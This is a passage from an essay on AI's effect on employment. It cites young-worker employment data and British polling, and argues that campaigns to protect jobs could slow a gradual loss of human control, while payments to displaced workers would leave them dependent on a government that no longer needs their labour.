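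One reply is that people are already feeling the early effects at work, and a graduate who can't find a first job can want the government to act without believing that AI threatens human control. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created.

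Jobs are also more closely tied than data centers to the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, because work is one of the main reasons companies and governments need people. A campaign to keep people in important jobs could therefore slow the loss of control even if its supporters thought only about their wages. But voters worried about their income might accept money instead. A monthly payment to everyone who lost work to AI would ease the hardship and probably quiet the protests, but it would leave those people dependent on a government that no longer needed their labour.
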